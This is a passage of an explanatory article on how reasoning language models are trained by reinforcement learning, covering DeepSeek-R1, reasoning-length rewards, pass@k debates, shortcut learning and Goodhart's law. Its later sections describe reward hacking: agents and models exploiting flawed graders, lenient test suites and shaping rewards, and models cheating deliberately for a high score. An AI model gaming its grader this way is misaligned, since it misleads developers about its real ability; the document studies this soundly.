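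DeepSeek then used the improved model to generate many more responses and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 examples of reasoning. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model on both sets. The final stage of reinforcement learning combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with the reward models for helpfulness and safety.

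The pipeline also shaped how R1 words its reasoning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues chose this style because users find it more engaging. They warn that it may lead people to trust the model too much, and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects their engineering, not human-like intelligence.

R1 improved on R1-Zero mostly in following instructions, writing and programming. It scored 83.3 per cent on a test of following instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6. After the first round of fine-tuning, accuracy on the 2024 AIME was only 59.0 per cent, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. The first stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0 per cent, and the finished model reached 79.8 per cent, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8 per cent,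 below R1-Zero's 88.1. R1 also solved 75 per cent of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, so it had not simply memorised the 2024 problems.

Renting the computing power to train both R1-Zero and R1 would have cost about $294,000 in total. This excludes the cost of training the base model, without which the later training would not have worked.

### How developers train reasoning models in 2026

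Developers disclose different amounts about their methods, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is among the fuller accounts. DeepSeek now trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. The company combines more than ten of them by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own responses and learns to match its teachers' probabilities for each next token. Training reduces the loss

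L = Σᵢ wᵢ · D(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from a teacher's, and wᵢ is the weight given to that teacher. A verifier provides one number for a response that may run to thousands of tokens. A teacher provides a probability for every possible token at every position, so the student has much more to learn from.

For tasks without an automatic check, DeepSeek now uses the model in training as the grader. The model writes assessments of responses using a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but a model grading its own kind of work may overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

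The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler approach. Mellum2's developers used a variant of GRPO and trained only on prompts whose answers could be checked automatically and unambiguously, so that errors in a reward model could not overwhelm the learning signal. They produced two separate models, only one of which reasons at length.

### Learning how long to think

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can teach it to reason longer on harder problems. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens and solved 61.8 per cent, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent. Taking a vote among 16 GPT-4o responses hardly improved its score, although together they used more tokens than R1. Each of those responses started from scratch, whereas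 R1 could build on its earlier attempts within a single response.

But GRPO gives two correct responses the same advantage even if one is ten times as long, so it does little to teach the model to stop early. This leads to overthinking, long reasoning that does not improve the answer. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, measured overthinking in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's responses. They let the model solve 500 mathematics problems, cut its reasoning short, and added a sentence saying that it had enough information to answer.

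Given only the first three-quarters of its reasoning, the model still solved over 90 per cent of the problems it had originally solved. With half, it solved about three-quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. Some wrong answers also became right. Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary, but a fixed cut is a crude remedy because losing up to one correct answer in ten is a large loss for saving a quarter of the tokens. The model also has to decide when to stop without knowing how long its full reasoning would have been.

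Developers can instead include length in the reward. A plain penalty on tokens would reward a short wrong answer more than a long wrong one, so Han and colleagues give a length bonus only to correct responses. The shortest correct response to a question gets the largest bonus, the longest gets the smallest, and the rest fall in between. For example, if three correct responses contain 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and the bonus ranges from 1 down to 0.2, the middle response gets 0.6.

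The bonus can only favour short responses if the model writes some. Among 500 responses to one mathematics problem, hardly any contained fewer than 1,000 tokens. During training, Han and colleagues therefore cut off some of the model's own chains of thought at several points, had it answer from there, and added the resulting responses to the group. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way gave responses 46.3 per cent shorter, and its accuracy rose by 4.6 per cent.

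A bonus for shorter responses also changes which method of solving a problem earns more reward. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, halving the tempting answer earns more than setting up an equation because it takes fewer tokens.

Another approach is to let the user choose how much the model reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* offers three modes, and the company trained specialist models for each with different length penalties and limits on how much text they could handle. Its descriptions of the modes closely follow dual-process theory, from "fast, intuitive responses based on habits or simple rules" to slower, conscious analysis. The highest mode also adds an instruction to the prompt to be thorough and take no shortcuts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a later model, found that accuracy and length both rose steadily with the effort setting in reasoning and agent tasks.

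A model can also learn to choose for itself. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained one to decide both whether to reason and for how long. They first had a reference model answer each training question several times, recording how often it succeeded and how many tokens it used on average. A response then earned the reward

r = V × (1 + λδ) − α

V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, α is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate, and δ sets the size of the efficiency bonus. A correct answer without reasoning gets the full bonus (λ = 1). For a correct answer with reasoning,

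λ = exp(−αT / τ)

where T is the number of tokens in the response and τ is the reference model's average. Suppose the reference model always solves a question. A correct response of average length then keeps 41 per cent of the bonus, and one twice as long keeps 17 per cent. On a question that the reference model solves one time in ten, the corresponding figures are 91 and 84 per cent. Long reasoning therefore costs much more on easy questions than on hard ones. During training, half of the responses had to begin without reasoning, so that the model would learn when it could do without.

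Shim and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's responses. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems it solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) rose from 46.0 to 56.0 per cent, while its average response shrank from 14,195 to 10,236 tokens. On a benchmark with five levels of difficulty, the model reasoned on about a fifth of the easiest problems and more than 70 per cent of the hardest. A rival method, LC-R1, cut the average AIME response to 7,972 tokens but lowered pass@3 to 36.0 per cent.

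The length control probably does not fully explain the higher accuracy. DeepScaleR-Preview, another 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same set of problems, reached 58.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME with only 8,473 tokens. The new method had a clearer advantage on altered grade-school word problems, where it matched DeepScaleR-Preview's accuracy with about 22 per cent fewer tokens. But it does not always shorten reasoning. On those word problems, the trained model wrote more than the model it started from, and a 7-billion-parameter version wrote more on the AIME.

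### Training long reasoning into smaller models and shorter answers

People can turn a deliberate solution into an intuitive one with practice, as Boissin and colleagues found with the bat-and-ball puzzle. Developers try to do something similar with distillation, which trains one model on another's output.

Distillation can reduce the computation long reasoning requires without shortening it. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on the 800,000 examples from R1's pipeline, with no further reinforcement learning. A distilled 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6 per cent of the 2024 AIME. A base model of the same size, which they trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, solved 47.0 per cent. For a small model, imitating good reasoning took less computation and worked better than discovering it through reinforcement learning. But the small models also learned to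 write at length like R1, and the overthinking that Han and colleagues reported was in one of these models.

To get faster answers, developers have to train the model on less text than the original reasoning contained. Han and colleagues did this with shortened chains of thought. A developer could go further and train only on the question and the answer that long reasoning produced. Feng and colleagues had a partial success of this kind when they trained a model on the results of tree search. The model became more accurate without search, but it still wrote out its steps.

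Developers probably cannot compress all reasoning into an immediate answer, because a model that answers at once can do only as many steps in sequence as its layers allow. Shim and colleagues trained a model that could skip reasoning on any problem and earned a larger bonus for a correct answer when it did. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, it still reasoned on every problem.

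## Whether the training adds ability or brings out what was there

A higher score after training can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Accuracy on a single try can't distinguish these. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became far more accurate on the AIME during training, but its base model might already have solved many of the same problems occasionally. Researchers therefore compare pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries, before and after training.

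If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging this chance over all the problems in a benchmark gives pass@k. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k. If c of the answers are correct, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer.

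Suppose a benchmark has two problems. On each try, a base model has a 0.30 probability of solving the first and a 0.02 probability of solving the second. For a trained model, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.

| Tries (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

When each model gets seven or more tries at a problem, the base model is more likely than the trained one to get it right at least once. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model is better if they can check hundreds.

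### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues reported the same crossing in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by RLVR, using six benchmarks that ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images. The trained models were ahead when given one try per problem, but the models they started from caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then passed them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries.

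Yue and colleagues found that a base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could. They took 16 of the trained model's responses to each of two AIME problems and measured the probability that the base model assigned to them, token by token. The responses were about as probable as the likeliest of the base model's own. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 kept falling. Replacing GRPO with any of five other algorithms made little difference.

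Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and does not teach it new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's responses (distillation) beat its base model however many tries each was given, presumably because R1 supplied solutions that the smaller model would not have found.

### What many tries can measure

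An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23 per cent of the problems within 256 tries. Lucky guesses probably help base models more, because their answers vary more. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its tries. On the grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing does not explain why the curves crossed. The curves also crossed in programming, where a solution had to pass a set of tests.

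A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 500 tries on average, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256. Even a program that picked tokens at random would write any proof, given enough tries. Pass@k measures how likely a model is to produce a correct answer within k tries, so it cannot show that the model lacks a solution altogether.

### Why training can lose solutions

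Rewarding correct answers can make a model stop finding some of them. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces this loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 92.3 per cent of groups of eight responses contain no correct one, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from those groups. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer before training rewards it. When Zhou kept the model close to its base on problems where the base model had failed all eight tries, both pass@1 and the number of problems solved in many tries rose compared with ordinary GRPO.

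Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to training that goes on too long. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1. More training on the problem cannot raise that figure, but pushes the model towards a few favoured solutions. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth rounds, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

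Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed to solve in 256 tries became solvable, mostly early in training. The total still fell because a larger number of problems that the base model had solved became unsolved. Some of these changes could be chance, since a model may solve a hard problem in one set of 256 tries and fail in the next. Their other experiment gives stronger evidence of a gain. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks. These updates had no correct answers to reinforce, so they could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely.

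Chen and colleagues then built a training method that gives such problems most of the weight. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. So the fall that Yue and colleagues observed is avoidable, and that fall does not show that the trained models learned nothing new. There is still little evidence that reward alone makes many more problems solvable.

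In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) reported larger gains. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the edge of what a model could solve. They then trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge, followed by ordinary GRPO. Three such rounds raised pass@256 above the base models' by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models succeeded in 226 of 538 cases in which a base model had failed to solve a test problem, but they failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

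Because the teacher provided solutions, this result does not contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that distillation adds ability. Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models had already learned from a later version of R1, yet it solved only 15.2 per cent of the MATH500 problems on the first try. If the test conditions lowered the starting scores, part of the improvement may reflect ability the models already had.

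### Which changes produce the gain

To find out what training changed, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version they had trained by GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, training raised accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. Replacing about 4 per cent of the tokens in this way raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, achieving nine-tenths of the gain from training.

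Some of those tokens were simple. The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same recovered about a third of the gain. But the rest could not be copied by rule. The trained model often wrote "Wait", and when Zhang and colleagues inserted that word at fixed kinds of places in the base model's text, accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent. In the successful solutions they examined, three-quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording.

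The experiment supports the view that RLVR mostly brings out existing ability, since the base model could write 96 per cent of a good solution. However, the remaining 4 per cent of tokens steered everything that followed, and only the trained model could choose those tokens well. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.6 per cent for the base model and 61.4 per cent for the trained one. Its lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the trained model suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its pass@256 implies. As Zhang and colleagues point out, none of this shows whether the trained model can reach solutions that the base model never could.

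Other researchers have studied the vectors inside the networks, often with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each vector down into a few active "features" from a long list. People can interpret many of these features. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this tool to a 1.5-billion-parameter model throughout training. The features that grew the most were those marking the layout of a solution, such as arithmetic signs and breaks between steps. Adding these features to the untrained model's vectors raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, about the same as training did. However, the scoring required answers in a set format, and accuracy changed much less when Du and colleagues ignored the format. In short training runs, much of the improvement therefore came from putting answers in a form the grader could read. This may be one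 reason some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which Du and colleagues regard as a modest gain in reasoning. They also found 29 grade-school problems that a related model got right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 tries at each.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports more internal change, especially from hard problems. In its experiments, a model was trained separately on easy, medium and hard problems. Thirty-five features became more closely tied to reasoning words only when the model was trained on hard problems, compared with 5 only for easy problems and 4 only for medium ones. But the autoencoder had learned these features from a fully trained model, so a feature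 that grew may have been faintly present from the start.

The new features did not make the model better at mathematics either. Training on hard problems alone gave the worst results, and it often strengthened superficial patterns, such as the letters that label points in geometry. When a model rarely solves a problem, its few successes may be accidents. The model answered one geometry question with 40 and no reasoning, and received the full reward because 40 was correct.

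Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found almost no change during training in how well a model's internal vectors reveal errors in its reasoning. They examined 13 successive versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, as it trained. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions to grade-school problems and tested whether a simple classifier could detect them from the vectors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for every version. A similar classifier, used to tell early versions from late ones, scored 0.93 on vectors from the final answer but little better than chance on vectors from the reasoning.

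Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR leaves reasoning unchanged, but their evidence is narrower than that. Recognising a planted arithmetic error is only one part of reasoning, training raised accuracy by just 3.3 points, and the earliest version they examined had already been through 200 training steps. They also found that pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, whereas Yue and colleagues would have predicted a fall. The rise amounts to three of the 128 problems tested.

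### When reward alone should produce thinking

Thinking earns no reward in itself and delays the answer, so it is not obvious why training with reward would encourage it. Hanna and Corrado (2025) analysed this question mathematically in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* "Model-free" means the agent learns from reward without using a model of its environment to plan.

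Their agent has a situation s and a thought state τ, and both influence what it does. An ordinary action can change the situation and earn a reward. A thought action changes only τ and uses up a step. Each step of delay multiplies future reward by a discount γ, a number below 1. Let v(s, τ) be the reward the agent can expect if it carries on as it does now, and q(s, τ, a) the reward it can expect if it first takes action a. When the agent improves its behaviour, it will choose a thought that leads to a new thought state τ′ only if

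γ · v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

The agent must therefore already behave better in τ′ than in τ, by enough to make up for the delay. It can learn from reward to switch to a useful way of acting, which Hanna and Corrado call a sub-policy, but only if it already has that sub-policy.

In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent stands in a corridor with a goal at the right-hand end. In one thought state it walks left, and in the other it walks right. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch thought states and then walk to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks right in either state and no longer thinks. They prove that the best possible agent of this kind never thinks, because it can store the right action for every situation. Language models cannot do this on hard problems, because their fixed number of layers limits what they can work out before the next token.

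Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the condition by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. Including worked steps in the prompt improved every model's accuracy, in one case from 5 to 96 per cent. But the steps contained the correct running totals, so the model only had to do the last addition. The test shows that these models can use good steps when given them, but not that they would write such steps themselves.

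A further experiment shows that adding ability and bringing it out can be hard to separate. Hanna and Corrado trained an agent by imitation to walk to one corner of a grid after the label A and to the opposite corner after the label B. They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order. The agent learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. It learned much faster than an agent that could not output the labels, and agents without the earlier training never learned the task. The agent had learned both walks in the earlier training and learned to combine them reliably from the reward.

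### From puzzles to open problems

In 2025, sceptics often cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published that June. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, and as the puzzles approached that size, the models began to reason less. Alex Lawsen replied that the test required the models to list every move. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write, and the models did well when asked for a program that would produce the moves. Some of the test's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later replicated the tests and found that models easily solved large river crossings when a solution existed, but still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi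 at around eight disks.

Reasoning systems now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

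These results show that reasoning systems can do more than reproduce solutions people have already found, because no finished proof existed for the models to recall. A proof that passes Lean is also not a lucky guess, although a correct AIME answer may be. *The Illusion of Thinking* described real failures of particular models in 2025, but not a general limit on what reasoning systems can work out.

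The results do not show how much of this ability came from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the base models they started from, but outsiders cannot do that here because the laboratories have not released the base models or the full details of the training. Outsiders therefore cannot separate the effects of reward from those of better training text, distillation, or search and checking around the model. With enough tries and a proof checker, a base model might have found some of the same proofs.

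At this level of difficulty, "enough tries" can be more than anyone could run. Suppose a proof depends on 100 choices and a base model makes each one correctly half the time. It would find the proof about once in 10³⁰ tries. If training on easier problems raised its success at each choice to 95 per cent, it would find the proof about once in 170 tries. The training would have made the proof practical to find, even though it only made the model more reliable at choices it could already make.

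## Why a score cannot tell the intended solution from a shortcut

Reward makes a model more reliable at whatever earned the reward, which may not be the method its developers had in mind. Simpler networks had the same problem years before anyone trained language models to reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but in all of these the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. When the shapes appeared in other places, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position.

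Other rules would have worked just as well. The moons were smaller than the stars, so a network could have counted white pixels, or it could have gone by shape, as people do. Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules into nested classes according to how far they generalise:

| Where the rule works | Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not even on the training pictures | Not a solution | Answer "star" if there is a white pixel |
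| Only on the training pictures | Overfitting | Memorise every picture |
| Also on new pictures of the same kind | Shortcut | Go by position |
| Also on pictures of a different kind | Intended solution | Go by shape |

Developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set. The test can show that a network has memorised its training pictures, but not that it relies on position, because the pictures in both sets follow the same pattern.

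Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, define a shortcut in terms of a network's average error L. If θ* is the intended solution and θₛ the shortcut, then

L_in(θₛ) ≈ L_in(θ*), but L_out(θₛ) ≫ L_out(θ*)

where "in" stands for data like the training data and "out" for data that differ from it. They illustrated this with two curves, 1.5x⁵ + 2x and 1.5x⁴ + 2x. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the curves are never more than about 0.12 apart, but at x = 2 the gap is 24. Wen and colleagues trained networks on noisy points from the x⁵ curve between 0 and 1. A network that received x⁴ as an extra input fitted these points about as well as one that received x⁵. Between 1 and 2, though, it followed the wrong curve. Its typical error was 0.26 measured against the x⁴ curve and 9.06 against the x⁵ curve, which had produced its training data.

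Shortcuts also turn up in medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks that detect pneumonia work at other hospitals. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, performance was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in its scans. Knowing the hospital helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals see much more pneumonia than others.

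A program can score well by recognising only which hospital a scan came from. Suppose hospital A finds pneumonia in 30 per cent of its scans and hospital B in 1 per cent, and each supplies 1,000 scans. If the program ranks every scan from A above every scan from B and breaks ties at random, it will rank a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above one without 78 per cent of the time. When both scans come from the same hospital, it will do so only half the time, which is no better than chance.

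A score depends only on a rule's outputs on the scored cases, so two rules that agree on all of those cases get the same score, even if they work differently and would disagree on other cases. Adding cases helps only if the rules disagree on some of them. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually still contain shortcuts. For example, most cows stand on grass even in a set of a million photographs, so a rule that detects grass instead of cows would still score well.

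Factors other than the score determine which rule a network learns. In the curve experiment, the deciding factor was the extra input. In the stars-and-moons experiment, it was partly the network's design, because a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have taken that shortcut. For a language model in training, it also matters which methods the model already tries and how often they pass.

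### When the reward itself is wrong

The halving rule for the bat-and-ball puzzle is a shortcut like the hospital detector, and checking answers against a correct key cannot reveal it on puzzles of that form. In training by reward, the grader may also give a high score to a bad response. The model writes its own responses during training, so it can come across mistakes in the grader that nobody anticipated.

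The behaviours that people often call cheating differ in what has gone wrong. When a model has learned a shortcut from its data, its answers are right on the training cases, so someone has to test it on different cases to find the fault. When a model exploits a flaw in the grader, its response is already bad on the training case, and a better grader would mark it down. Cheating is deliberate if the model also produces the response because it expects a high score, despite having information that the developers don't want this. Neither the score nor the response is enough to establish that the model had this reason.

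*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) uses "reward hacking" broadly enough to include the pneumonia networks. It describes a progression from exploits that simple algorithms found more or less by accident to behaviour that looks premeditated. The broad term is convenient, but it covers failures that need different fixes, such as more varied X-rays for the pneumonia networks and a better grader where the grader is faulty.

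The best-known example of an agent exploiting a flawed score comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets repeatedly. This was not deliberate cheating, because the agent knew nothing about races or what its designers wanted.

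DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, one that an agent gets along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best, unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward adds points when the boat reaches a better position and subtracts them when it goes back, so driving in circles gains nothing overall.

Some flaws in a reward are too small for developers to notice when they design it. After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score responses higher than others to the same problem if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's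 output but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin".

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It had retired the Nerdy personality by then, but GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. A model's responses can become training data for the next model, so removing a faulty reward does not necessarily remove the habit it produced.

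### Why hard tasks favour shortcuts

How quickly a shortcut spreads depends on how well the alternatives score. Suppose a model tries an honest route to the answer 98 per cent of the time and a shortcut 2 per cent of the time. The shortcut always passes the check and earns a reward of 1. The honest route passes with probability h, so its average reward is h.

At every update, training multiplies each route's weight by e to the power of its average reward, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an update of this form for a learner that seeks reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its current behaviour. After t updates, the ratio of the two weights is

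shortcut / honest = (0.02 / 0.98) × e^((1 − h)t)

The shortcut catches up when this ratio reaches 1, at t = ln(49) / (1 − h), or about 3.89 / (1 − h).

| How often the honest route passes | Updates until the shortcut overtakes it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 7.8 |
| 90% | 39 |
| 99% | 389 |
| 100% | never |

The intended solution passes 10 per cent of the time on the hard task and 90 per cent of the time on the easy one, and the shortcut displaces it about nine times as fast on the hard task.

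The score on the hard task rises from 12 per cent to 99 per cent by the tenth update, which would look like excellent progress. But the intended method has not improved, and the share of responses that solve the problem with it falls from 9.8 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the same period.

Making the shortcut rarer at the start gives little protection. If the model initially uses it once in 5,000 responses instead of once in 50, the shortcut still becomes more common than the intended solution after 9.5 updates instead of 4.3.

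This is an idealised model, so the numbers of updates are meaningful only relative to each other. Real training also changes the honest route, which may become reliable before the shortcut spreads. GRPO scales rewards differently and learns only from the responses it samples. A group of 16 responses has a 28 per cent chance of containing a shortcut that the model tries 2 per cent of the time, but only a 0.3 per cent chance if the model tries it once in 5,000 responses. Training may therefore never reinforce a rare shortcut.

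Rad and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about imperfect verifiers. They define J as the share of correct solutions that pass minus the share of wrong solutions that pass. If J is positive, wrong solutions die out in their model, and verifier errors only slow this down. At J = 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as long. If J is negative, wrong solutions take over. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted verdicts, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted.

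But this analysis gives all wrong solutions the same chance of passing. Suppose correct solutions pass 90 per cent of the time and wrong ones 10 per cent, so J is 0.8. If the wrong solutions that pass all use a single trick that always works, the trick earns more reward on average than a correct solution and, under the multiplicative rule, will spread. As it spreads, a growing share of wrong solutions passes, and J eventually turns negative. Random errors in a verifier are therefore much less dangerous than errors a model can exploit repeatedly.

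Averages can hide this difference in practice too. Experiments in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used real test suites that were too lenient but still separated correct programs from wrong ones on average. Wrong programs did not become more common overall, but close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an auditor could have identified beforehand.

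### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about a version of this general principle in 1975, when discussing British monetary policy. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied the four to reward models that learn from people's preferences.

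Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a proxy score S equals the true quality X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed around zero. Selecting a response with a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for a lucky error. The expected quality of a response with score s is

E[X | S = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means better quality on average. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less effective without ever making it harmful.

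Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a pattern holds over the range of the training data but fails beyond it. Longer answers may be better up to a page, but a reward model trained only on answers up to that length may give its highest scores to ten-page answers. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the system being scored manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

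One might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but always safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected rewards under the two reward functions, and are unrelated to the J used by Rad and colleagues. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

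In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is safe, even though it ignores the kitchen, because switching to a choice of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the owner's score.

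That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, which is worth 0.5 points on both measures. If it instead cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen, the proxy falls to 0.4 while the true value rises to 1.4, so the two measures rank the two behaviours in opposite orders.

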